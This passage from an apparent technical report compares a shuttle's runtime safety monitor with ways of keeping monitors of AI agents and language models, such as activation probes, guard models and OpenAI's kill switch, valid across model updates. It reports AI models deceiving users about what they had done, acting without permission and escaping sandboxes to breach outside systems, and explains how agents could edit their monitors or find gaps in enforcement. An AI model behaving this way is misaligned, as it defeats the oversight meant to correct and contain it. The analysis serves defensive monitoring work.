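This is 100 times the original accident rate, and better monitor code would not reduce it. The needless braking that led to Tesla's October 2021 recall also came from wrong values supplied by neural networks.

A monitor that is cautious only about what it can observe doesn't solve this problem. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft landing while ground vehicles move about below, where the monitor has only the vehicles' perceived locations, not their true ones. The paper calls a monitor cautious if its risk estimate is never lower than an ideal monitor's from the same observations, but even the ideal monitor can be wrong when the observations don't match reality.

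The shuttle's monitor can avoid the shared network by measuring distance with its own laser scanner and a short conventional program. The scanner may mistake steam or a drifting plastic bag for an obstacle and cause more needless braking. It also has to cover the whole area the shuttle could enter. The benefit probably outweighs these drawbacks for a low-speed vehicle on a fixed route.

If the monitor has to use a learned perception model, that model is part of the safety mechanism. A company that retrains it with every planner release in effect changes the monitor 26 times a year, even if nobody edits the braking rule. The company can keep a separate, frozen copy for the monitor, sign it with the monitor's keys and change it only after running the monitor's full set of tests, while the planner uses a newer version. This makes updates safer, but the two copies may still share weaknesses from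 their common training data, so the monitor's perception is not independent of the planner's.

### NVIDIA's design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA describes its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as pairing a learned "end-to-end" model, which turns sensor data into a driving plan, with a parallel "classical safety stack". The system is level 2, so the driver must supervise it.

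NVIDIA's (2025) diagram of Halos, its wider safety system, shows the conventional side with its own perception, prediction and planning. The car's controls receive either a validated plan from the learned model or a fallback plan. Ars Technica's *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes’ advanced new driver assist*, by a reporter who rode in the car, describes a rules-based check meant to catch any mistake in the model's path before the car follows it. TechDefused reports NVIDIA's claim that a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses which of the two systems is active.

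This arrangement resembles Simplex, with the evaluator as the monitor and switch. But the fallback is a complete driving system that, according to the same report, took five to seven years to develop. Littlewood and Rushby's argument requires a simple monitor that an assessor can treat as possibly perfect, and an assessor could not plausibly treat so much software that way.

NVIDIA claims its two stacks provide redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. Mercedes-Benz lists 10 cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, and says a single high-performance computer processes their raw data. Using several kinds of sensor gives some protection, since low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. However, neither company's account identifies which sensors each stack uses. If both stacks depend on the cameras to recognise pedestrians, separate software won't help when the cameras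 miss one.

RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that both stacks run on one chip. The website is a weak source, but its account is consistent with Mercedes-Benz's description of a single computer. If so, a failure of that chip or its power supply could stop both stacks and leave only the driver and any separate brake electronics. For a planned S-Class robotaxi, which cannot rely on a driver, NVIDIA describes redundant computers and adds lidar (laser scanning) to the cameras and radar.

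The companies have published even less about updates. NVIDIA says that the CLA's design may allow over-the-air upgrades, and TechDefused reports that the learned model will be updated continuously. These accounts don't establish whether the classical stack and evaluator ship in the same package, who signs them, or whether engineers test the evaluator again with each new model. An assessor would need those answers and a list of the sensors and training data that both stacks use before accepting the stacks as independent.

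Road experience cannot yet settle the question, because Mercedes-Benz does not expect the system to reach the United States and Germany until the first half of 2027. Customers in China can already buy it, but heise's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* reports that Mercedes-Benz works with a different software company, Momenta, there, so Chinese driving records are not evidence about NVIDIA's two stacks.

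### Updates with a guarantee given in advance

Developers would have less to re-check if they could prove, before retraining a controller, that no permitted update would make it worse in some specified way. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, propose a method for this. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their method finds limits for those numbers:

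1. Engineers choose a property to preserve, such as 95% accuracy on the original task.
2. They give every weight a permitted interval around its current value.
3. A program calculates the worst result that any combination of permitted weights could produce on a set of test examples.
4. An optimiser looks for the widest intervals whose worst result still satisfies the property.
5. After any later training, the program moves each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest permitted value.

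The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the developer uses later, because step 5 always returns the weights to the certified region. It covers only the chosen property, so the updated network may still perform badly on its new task. Checking one set of intervals takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.

The main difficulty is that the range of possible outputs grows with the network's depth. Suppose each layer of a very simple network multiplies its input by a weight between 0.8 and 1.2. An input of 1 can become anything from 0.8 to 1.2 after one layer, and anything from 0.1 to 6.2 after ten. In a realistic network, the calculated range also includes results that no single set of weights could produce. The method compensates by making the early layers' weight intervals so narrow that those layers hardly change.

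The experiments reflect this limit. In one, a small network learned handwritten digits two at a time. In another, the researchers trained a larger image classifier on its first task and then updated only its last layer. For hate-speech detection, they updated a single layer that used the fixed outputs of large language models. None of these networks controlled a vehicle. The method often matched or exceeded established ways of preserving old skills, and it gave a guaranteed minimum that ordinary methods lack.

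The number of test examples also limits what a re-check can certify. The researchers correct for a finite test set with a formula that adds a margin of about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence. This is acceptable for a classifier that has to be right 90% of the time. Certifying a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same formula takes about 1.5 million examples, even if the worst calculated result contains no failures. The examples must also be independent, so a developer cannot count successive frames from one video as separate examples.

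Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that such guarantees could support planned updates to medical devices, for which the US Food and Drug Administration has published guidelines. For the shuttle's planner, a certificate would cover only situations like those in its test set. An updated planner can pass all of those tests and then approach parked vans faster, creating situations that the old planner never encountered. Engineers therefore still have to measure how often the planner issues hazardous commands after each update.

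## Which vehicle assumptions fail for large models

The shuttle's design relies on ordinary facts that engineers seldom write down. A scanner can measure the distance to an obstacle, braking makes the vehicle safer, and the planner cannot rewrite the program that checks it. Engineers can count on fewer such facts with a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They can count on fewer still with an agent, a system that acts on the model's text by running commands, opening web pages or spending money. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists functional safety certification among the requirements that governance frameworks for purely digital AI lack.

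Suppose the shuttle operator also uses an agent to order spare parts and maintain the software at its depot. The agent's supplier replaces its model every few weeks, much as the developer replaces the planner.

### A hazard that someone can measure

Some of the depot agent's hazards have the same form as the shuttle's. If the agent may spend at most €2,000 a day, a conventional program can check each order before it goes out:

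spent today + orders awaiting confirmation + new order ≤ €2,000

The second term serves the same purpose as the 0.8 metres that the shuttle's monitor adds for its check cycle. Without it, 20 copies of the agent could each read that €1,500 had been spent and place a €500 order, bringing the day's total to €11,500. The program should therefore reserve the money before it approves an order.

The same agent could also tell a mechanic that it had checked a part's specification when it hadn't. No instrument measures how misleading a sentence is. OpenAI ran into this problem in September 2026, when it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and because it pushed ahead with tasks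 without asking the user's permission. A program can partly enforce asking for permission by withholding a tool until the user approves, but detecting deception takes judgement from a person or another learned model.

Part of an agent's monitor can therefore be a conventional program that checks measurable limits and has its own update route, as on the shuttle. The part that makes judgements is learned, and it can become less accurate whenever the model changes.

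### Few and simple outputs

The shuttle's planner chooses a path and a speed, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰ different ten-token passages. If one of those passages is a program, that single output can set off thousands of actions. Model output can also endanger software that only reads it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI requires stronger isolation for work that runs model-generated code and for software that could be compromised while processing a model's outputs.

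Engineers can restore the assumption by narrowing what the agent can send. The depot agent could have one ordering tool that accepts a part number, a quantity and a supplier. With 5,000 parts, quantities up to 10 and three suppliers, there are 150,000 possible orders. At the 320 cases per second mentioned earlier, one processor core could run all of them through the monitor in about eight minutes. But an agent that also repairs software needs a command line, and the operator may have bought the agent to do those repairs.

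A series of permitted actions can also add up to something harmful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model's persistence on long tasks gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of such a model, the company saw failures that its earlier evaluations had missed. It paused access and restored it only after adding monitoring of entire tasks. A monitor that checks whole histories must handle far more varied input than one that checks single orders.

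Giving the agent a new tool changes what the monitor has to check, even if the model stays the same, so the monitor's reviewers should sign the list of tools as well as the monitor's code.

### A monitor small enough to verify

The shuttle's monitor fits on a few pages, and testers can try every combination of speed and distance. OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is much larger. Small classifiers called activation monitors read the model's internal signals at every token and pass suspicious cases to more elaborate systems. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes these systems as reviewer models, which examine the agent's reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents, which can read the full transcript. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the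 models it monitored.

Every layer of this system is learned, so Littlewood and Rushby's bound doesn't apply. The assessor has to use a measured miss rate instead, and needs evidence that the monitor and the model don't fail on the same cases. That evidence is harder to get for an activation monitor because it depends on the internal signals of the model it watches. Wang and colleagues find that shared representations and data can cause common-mode failure in systems where one model both acts and evaluates.

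A monitor's measured error rates also have to be very low. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are hazardous. A monitor that misses 5% of hazards lets one through every two days on average. If it also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless actions, people have to deal with about 1,000 false alarms a day. This is a good reason for using several layers, with fast classifiers first and slower investigators after them.

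The conventional limits are easier to verify, though not as easy as they look. A spending check can be one line of code. A list of permitted internet addresses may be equally short, but enforcing it depends on network equipment, cloud settings and every service the agent can reach from inside, so an assessor who checks only the list has verified a small part of the limit.

### An action that leads to safety

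For the shuttle, the safe action is to brake. Vehicle engineers can also misjudge which action is safe. Yang and colleagues recount how a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its planner began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

With a chatbot, withholding the rest of an answer is usually safe. OpenAI has built a stop of this kind for its research computers, which it announced in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

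1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system has ended the job, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for it.

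If Control Room fails, the engine rejects every request, much like brakes that engage when the power fails. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the research job may keep running without the model. It also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results or figures on false alarms.

The 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. An agent that acts every two seconds takes about 18 actions in 35 seconds and 1,800 in an hour, so faster detection would help much more than a faster switch.

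Stopping an agent can also do damage. Suppose the depot agent is moving 40,000 maintenance records to a new database, deleting each old record once it has copied it. If the monitor stops it halfway, the records are split between two systems, and a mechanic may not see that a shuttle's brakes are due for inspection. The agent should copy everything first, compare the two sets, and delete the old records only after someone approves. The monitor can then stop it safely at any time during the copying. In Simplex terms, this keeps the agent inside the recoverable region. A payment or an email can't be reliably undone, so the monitor has to check it before the agent sends it.

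Before the agent receives a new tool, someone has to work out how to stop the agent halfway through using it. The stopping code is the agent's fallback, so it belongs in the monitor's update route.

### A controller that cannot reach its monitor

The shuttle's planner runs on a different computer from the monitor, the monitor's memory is locked, and the planner has no tools for changing software. Coding agents do have such tools, so the depot agent may be able to edit the monitor's source code, settings and build scripts. It could do harm even without a hostile aim. If someone asks it to find out why orders keep failing, it might correctly identify the spending limit as the cause and raise it.

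OpenAI faced a version of this problem when it decided where to put its stop function. Raj reports that the company considered the code of individual research jobs unsuitable for critical protections, because many teams maintain it and it changes often. The inference layer is central and has fewer, more uniform code paths. This is essentially the same reasoning used to keep a monitor out of the planner's releases, and OpenAI's use of it is good evidence that it applies to language models. But a central program can still have the same authors and reviewers as everything around it, so the reasoning doesn't determine who may change Control Room or who verifies the change.

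A stop function also works only on jobs that go through it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside Control Room.

The depot's equivalent of the write lock would be an account for the agent that can't change the monitor's code, settings or logs, with the signing keys on devices that only people hold. The weak point would then be a tired engineer approving a change that the agent proposed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review became a bottleneck. If reviewers' hours stayed the same, they would have an eighth as much time for each line. A separate route for a short monitor that changes twice a year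 keeps those few changes out of the main review queue, so that someone has time to read them properly.

Keeping agents away from monitors will probably get harder. In August, OpenAI wrote that it expected models would soon drive most security work, including defence against other models.

### Separate authors

People outside the planner team write the shuttle's monitor, so one mistaken belief about the brakes is less likely to enter both programs. At Anthropic, by contrast, Claude could well have written part of the software that trains its successor, part of the monitor for that successor, and the review comments on both. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, counting lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. These figures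 cover the whole codebase, so the share for safety code may be higher or lower. A Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for defects before they merge.

Using the same model to write and review safety checks looks like a common cause of failure. If Claude tends to forget that a spending check has to count orders awaiting confirmation, the omission can enter every spending check it writes, and a reviewer based on the same model may overlook it for the same reason. Two copies of a model have identical training, so they have more in common than two engineers who learned from the same textbook.

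The worry remains despite Anthropic's evidence about automated review. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that a Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It describes these as mistakes its engineers had missed, so the result shows that a model can catch people's errors but gives little evidence of how well Claude catches its own.

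There are also reasons to doubt that shared authorship does much harm. A learned controller's behaviour comes largely from training data and rewards, so a slip in a program seldom produces a matching flaw in the model's decisions. For example, a programmer who forgets the pending orders weakens the monitor but doesn't make the agent more likely to order extra spare parts. Experiments with separately written programs showed that human authors aren't independent either. And for a short rule, tests can settle whether it is correct. If a tester runs all 150,000 possible orders through the check and compares the results with answers that somebody else worked out, it makes no difference whether a person or Claude wrote it.

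Shared authorship belongs in the dependent failure analysis, next to the shared compiler. For a one-page limit check, exhaustive tests and a careful human reader remove most of the risk. Shared authorship matters more for thousands of network settings, because nobody can test every combination. It matters most for a learned monitor if the watched model wrote or labelled the monitor's training examples, because the same error can then affect both the model's behaviour and the monitor's judgement. In that case, an assessor should add a figure for shared authorship to M, the rate at which a shared cause makes both fail. The operator can reduce the dependence by having people, or a model from another developer, write the monitor's tests from the requirement without seeing the code.

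### Updates in discrete, recorded versions

Planner 42 is a file with a hash, and the shuttle can look it up in a signed list. A released language model is also a file, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its written instructions, its tools, the documents it retrieves and its notes from earlier tasks. Three models, four sets of instructions, five sets of tools and two monitors give 120 combinations, compared with four in the shuttle's list of pairs. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't compute its hash and has to trust the provider's version name.

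During training, there is no fixed version to approve. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks, rewards success and adjusts the model's weights after each batch of attempts. If the weights change every ten minutes, a week of training produces about 1,000 versions. The model may be using tools throughout, and nobody can test each version with the monitor before it is used.

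OpenAI deals with this by approving the job. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The depot could similarly sign a single record of the model, instructions, tools and learned monitors, and approve it again when any of them changes. The spending limit doesn't need to be in the record, because it applies to every model.

Records also have to cover what a model has produced. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating data or grading other models. If such a model labelled training examples for a monitor, engineers would need to retrain that monitor, and a list of version numbers wouldn't be enough to find it.

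### Network, permission and spending limits

The main advantage of the shuttle's 15.5-metre limit is that it doesn't depend on the controller's version. A spending cap, a list of permitted addresses and a read-only account share this advantage, so the supplier can replace the agent's model without anyone having to rewrite, rebuild or re-sign these limits.

Such limits have nevertheless failed in practice. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got past their containment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September a configuration error gave an OpenAI model limited internet access during training, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

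In both cases, the rule was sound but its enforcement had a gap. The September case is more sobering because it came a month after OpenAI had described new controls meant to ensure that no single compromise could give access to the internet. OpenAI also acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run that used tools.

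A limit that doesn't depend on the model's version still needs testing when the model changes. The shuttle's planner doesn't look for ways around the monitor, but an agent that finds one way blocked may try others. Suppose one action in a million finds a gap by chance. An agent that takes 10,000 actions has a 1% chance of finding it, and 1,000 such agents would find it about ten times. A more capable model may need far fewer attempts. Littlewood and Rushby's worst case, in which an imperfect monitor fails whenever the controller does, is very pessimistic for a shuttle but much less so for a capable agent.

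In September, the learned monitors caught the breach that the network limit missed. Business Today reports that they flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July incident through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after July and already knew what had happened. Still, the two results together are a good argument for using both learned monitors and network limits, and for not shipping them in the same release.

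### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. For the shuttle, a safety case would combine the stopping-distance proof, the brake measurements and the dependent failure analysis.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges with each gain in capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports what the guidelines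 ask of containment and monitoring:

- Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and network perimeter, using intermediate versions of the model in training, and close the gaps they find.
- They should do the same with every service the model could touch during training.
- They should store transcripts of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them afterwards.
- Live monitoring should catch a high share of misaligned actions, alert a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically before harm occurs.

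IT之家 adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and any of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. In August, OpenAI only expected its staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out danger. The automatic pause is better because it still works when the person on call is asleep.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. As The Indian Express reports them, they describe what a monitor should do but don't specify who may change it or when developers must test it again. The blogger thezvi thought that full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today" but wasn't sure it would be enough.

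OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, commits the company to training frontier models with no live internet access. This goes further than its August description of isolating the higher-risk and untrusted work. A complete cut-off is easier to verify than a filter that lets some traffic through, so the new limit is closer to the shuttle's. The company also says that it doesn't rely on sandboxing alone, and that a model and its safeguards need a safety review before the model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. These reviews resemble the re-check that the shuttle's monitor gets with each new planner, although they may not cover every version change between stages.

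The cut-off applies only while the model is in training. IT之家 reports that once employees use a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal systems, and that OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. The agent therefore loses some of its version-independent limits when employees start using it, and safety depends more on the learned monitors.

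The table compares a chatbot that can only write text with an agent that has a command line and internet access.

| Assumption from the shuttle | Chatbot without tools | Agent with broad tools | Consequence for the monitor's update route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is a limit on measured quantities | Fails for most harmful text | Holds in part: for spending and access, but not for deception | Separate the fixed limits from the learned monitors |
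| The monitor is small enough to verify | Fails, because judging text takes a learned model | Holds in part: for fixed rules, but less so for the network that enforces them | Re-test learned monitors with each model |
| A known action leads to a safe state | Holds in most uses: stop the output | Holds in part: some actions have no undo | Approve a way to stop each tool before the agent gets it |
| The controller cannot affect the monitor or its update tools | Holds | Fails if the agent can edit the monitor's code or settings | Keep accounts and signing keys out of the agent's reach |
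| Outputs are few and simple | Fails | Fails, unless the agent has only narrow tools | Have the monitor's reviewers sign the list of tools |
| Controller and monitor have different authors | Holds in part: the same model may have written or labelled material for both | Holds in part, for the same reason | Have people or another developer's model write the tests |
| Updates arrive in discrete, recorded versions | Holds for a released model, fails during training | Holds in part: instructions, tools and memory change too | Sign a record of the whole configuration |
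| A fixed limit works for any version of the controller | Holds, for example for a cap on length | Holds for the rule, but a new model may find gaps in its enforcement | Leave the limit unchanged, but test it against each new model |

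## Keeping monitors valid when a language model is updated

The depot operator can leave the spending cap alone when the supplier replaces the agent's model, but a learned monitor may need a new threshold, a repair or a complete replacement. The amount of work depends mostly on the monitor's inputs.

### Guard models and activation monitors

A guard model, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, is a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. At the depot, it would read the agent's instructions and replies. Every language model produces text, so the operator can keep the same guard model when the agent's model changes. The guard model's accuracy may still fall if the new model writes differently, for instance in long tables that were rare in the guard model's training data.

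An activation monitor reads numbers inside the model. At each layer, the model turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 of them. The simplest activation monitor, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = weight 1 × activation 1 + weight 2 × activation 2 + …

The probe raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. Running it takes very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. But its weights suit only the model they were trained on. If retraining changes which positions in the list of activations indicate a dangerous request, the probe still applies its old weights to the old positions.

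Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, transferred linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes did no better than guessing, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length.

### An experiment with frozen probes

Operators update a model far more often than they swap it for an unrelated one. Evan Duan of the University of Michigan studied such updates in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, a June 2026 preprint. He trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and applied ordinary updates to the models.

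The four kinds of probe were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. For the last kind, the safe examples resembled unsafe ones. Duan trained each probe at six layers, with five samples of the training data, and tested it after up to 12 updates. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and sample.

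Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen unsafe prompt higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. He counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop. For example, a probe that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 ranks 10 pairs in 100 wrongly instead of 5. He considered a probe unusable if its AUC was below 0.70.

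Some updates compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An operator can keep the extra weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a compressed model.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
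|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Compression of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Compression of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Compression is meant to preserve a model's behaviour and seems to preserve most of its internal activation patterns too, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour, and nothing in the process keeps the activations close to those the probe was trained on.

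Large drops were most common in the probes for personal information (57% of cases), followed by those for harmful requests (36%), high-stakes situations (21%) and refusals (8%). Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the signals that the personal information probes used.

The figure of 2,520 overstates the evidence because it covers only 84 different combinations of model, monitor and update, each repeated across 30 combinations of layer and training sample. Separate and merged LoRA are also the same trained weights served in two ways, and they spoiled almost exactly the same probes.

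Bakker and Louizos repeated part of the experiment. Compression again lowered AUC by less than half a point (on a scale of 100) for a 7-billion-parameter model, but by 2 to 4 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on refusals lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 5 to 10 points. These probes used the same collection of prompts as Duan's refusal probes, which had been his most stable. Duan's 8% figure is therefore not a good enough reason for an operator to exempt a refusal monitor from testing.

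### Realignment

A probe can fail because the update erased the signal or because it moved the signal. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so most of the information was still in the models.

To keep using an old probe after a model update, the operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and records both sets of activations. A program then calculates a map that turns the new activations into close approximations of the old ones, which the old probe takes as input. The prompts don't need labels, because the program only uses pairs of activations that came from the same prompt.

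Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The updates had lowered the privacy probes' AUC by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment restored it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. As expected, the repair failed badly when he deliberately paired activations from different prompts.

He counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC or returned to above 0.70. By this generous definition, a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as repaired at 0.90, though the actual recoveries were usually better.

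The study is also limited by having one author, two models that are small by 2026 standards, and synthetic high-stakes examples. It did not test replacing a model with a newly trained successor of a different design. Realignment might work there too, but a new model can have longer activation vectors and different layers, and it may represent the hazard differently.

Bakker and Louizos propose a probe that depends less on a single model. They choose a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and measure the angle between a new prompt's activations and those of each anchor. The probe takes only these angles as input. Two models may have entirely different activations for the same prompts and still produce similar angles.

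After refusal fine-tuning, these probes lost at most 1.2 points on the 7-billion-parameter model, where ordinary probes lost 5 to 8. They can also transfer to another model without new labels, but not reliably. On one safety dataset, their average AUC was 95 on the original models and 86 after transfer between models used for development. On GPT-OSS-20B, which was outside that group, it fell to 58, not far above guessing. That last figure is imprecise because the newer models produced few unsafe answers to test on. Operators who use anchors may need to make fewer repairs, but they still need to test the probes.

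### The threshold can fail when AUC does not

A good AUC is not enough to keep a monitor in service. AUC measures the order of the scores, but the monitor acts on a threshold. Suppose harmless prompts have an average score of 0, harmful ones average 4, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. If an update moves every score by the same amount, the order doesn't change at all:

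| Effect of the update | AUC | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 1% | 95% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.998 | 9% | Almost 100% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.998 | 0.04% | 75% |

The last row is the dangerous one because, as on the shuttle, a quieter monitor can look like an improvement.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on 16 public model updates, including new released versions, which Duan's study lacked. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed. In the first group of nine tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight. In the second group of nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The groups differed in both the kind of update and the format of the prompts, so the results can't show which kind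 of update is worse.

In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 tests, and every monitor would have met Duan's criteria. In the earlier example of a million agent actions, a fifteenfold rise would increase daily false alarms from 1,000 to 15,000.

A simple fix is for the operator to keep a file of harmless prompts, run them through the new model, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach. In the first group of tests, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The file has to be large enough because with 1,000 prompts, only 10 lie above the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000 prompts, the range is about 0.8% to 1.2%. The monitor's reviewers should sign the file, since a few harmful prompts among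 the harmless ones could push the threshold too high.

Realignment often leaves the threshold wrong. In Shire and Kim's 27 tests, the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 every time with one common way of calculating the map, and 13 times with another. An operator should therefore set a probe's threshold again after realigning it.

A monitor whose false-alarm rate is still on target after an update may catch fewer hazards. Duan also measured the share of unsafe prompts that his probes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Across all updates, this share fell by a median of 10 percentage points for the harmful-request probes, although their median AUC fell by only 0.024. Measuring this share requires labelled examples of the hazard, which are harder to collect than harmless prompts.

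### Separate approval, shared timing

An activation monitor can have its own authors, tests, approvers and signing key, but it can't have an entirely separate release schedule. Suppose the depot's supplier moves from model 7 to model 8. A probe built for either model may be unreliable on the other, so the model and its probe must change together.

The shuttle avoided this problem because each new monitor had to work with the planner already in service. A probe trained for the new model's activations normally can't work with the old model, so the signed list of permitted pairs would contain only model 7 with probe 7 and model 8 with probe 8. During a staged release, some servers run the old pair and some the new one, so each server must choose its probe by the hash of the model it has loaded. If the operator goes back to model 7, probe 7 must also be restored.

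A new model usually requires a new probe or threshold, but the monitor's team can correct a faulty probe without waiting for a new model.

| Monitor | What it reads | Work after a model update | When it can ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Order amounts | Test that the new model can't get around it | At any time |
| Guard model | Text | Test it on the new model's output | At any time |
| Activation monitor | The model's internal signals | Set the threshold again, then realign or retrain if necessary | With each new model, and between models for corrections |

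Releasing the probe and the model together puts pressure on the people who approve the probe, because if they take longer, the model is delayed too. They need an alternative to rushing their approval, such as keeping model 7 in service or running a guard model on all of model 8's output for a few weeks.

All this requires access to the activations. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't read them, so the supplier has to maintain the probe. The customer can ask for the test results for each pair and run its own guard model.

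### An alarm, an audit and a limit on repairs

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a maintenance loop for guard models that uses small probes on the guard model's own activations. The probes estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong under the operator's written policy and reverse those that are probably wrong. Separate probes handle "safe" verdicts, where the only possible error is letting something harmful through, and "unsafe" verdicts, where the only possible error is blocking something harmless.

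Because these probes read the guard model, an update to the depot agent's model doesn't scramble their inputs. Fine-tuning the guard model does, and the operator then has to refit them. The loop works as follows:

1. Alarm: the program counts verdicts that look doubtful and raises an alarm when the count stays above its normal level. This needs no labels.
2. Audit: people or a language model label 300 recent items according to the policy.
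3. Candidate repair: a program refits the small probes on the new labels and leaves the guard model unchanged.
4. Acceptance: testers score the candidate on 300 other labelled items. The share of unsafe items caught may be at most five percentage points below its earlier level, and the share of harmless items blocked at most five points above.
5. Escalation: if four attempts fail, engineers fine-tune the guard model itself.

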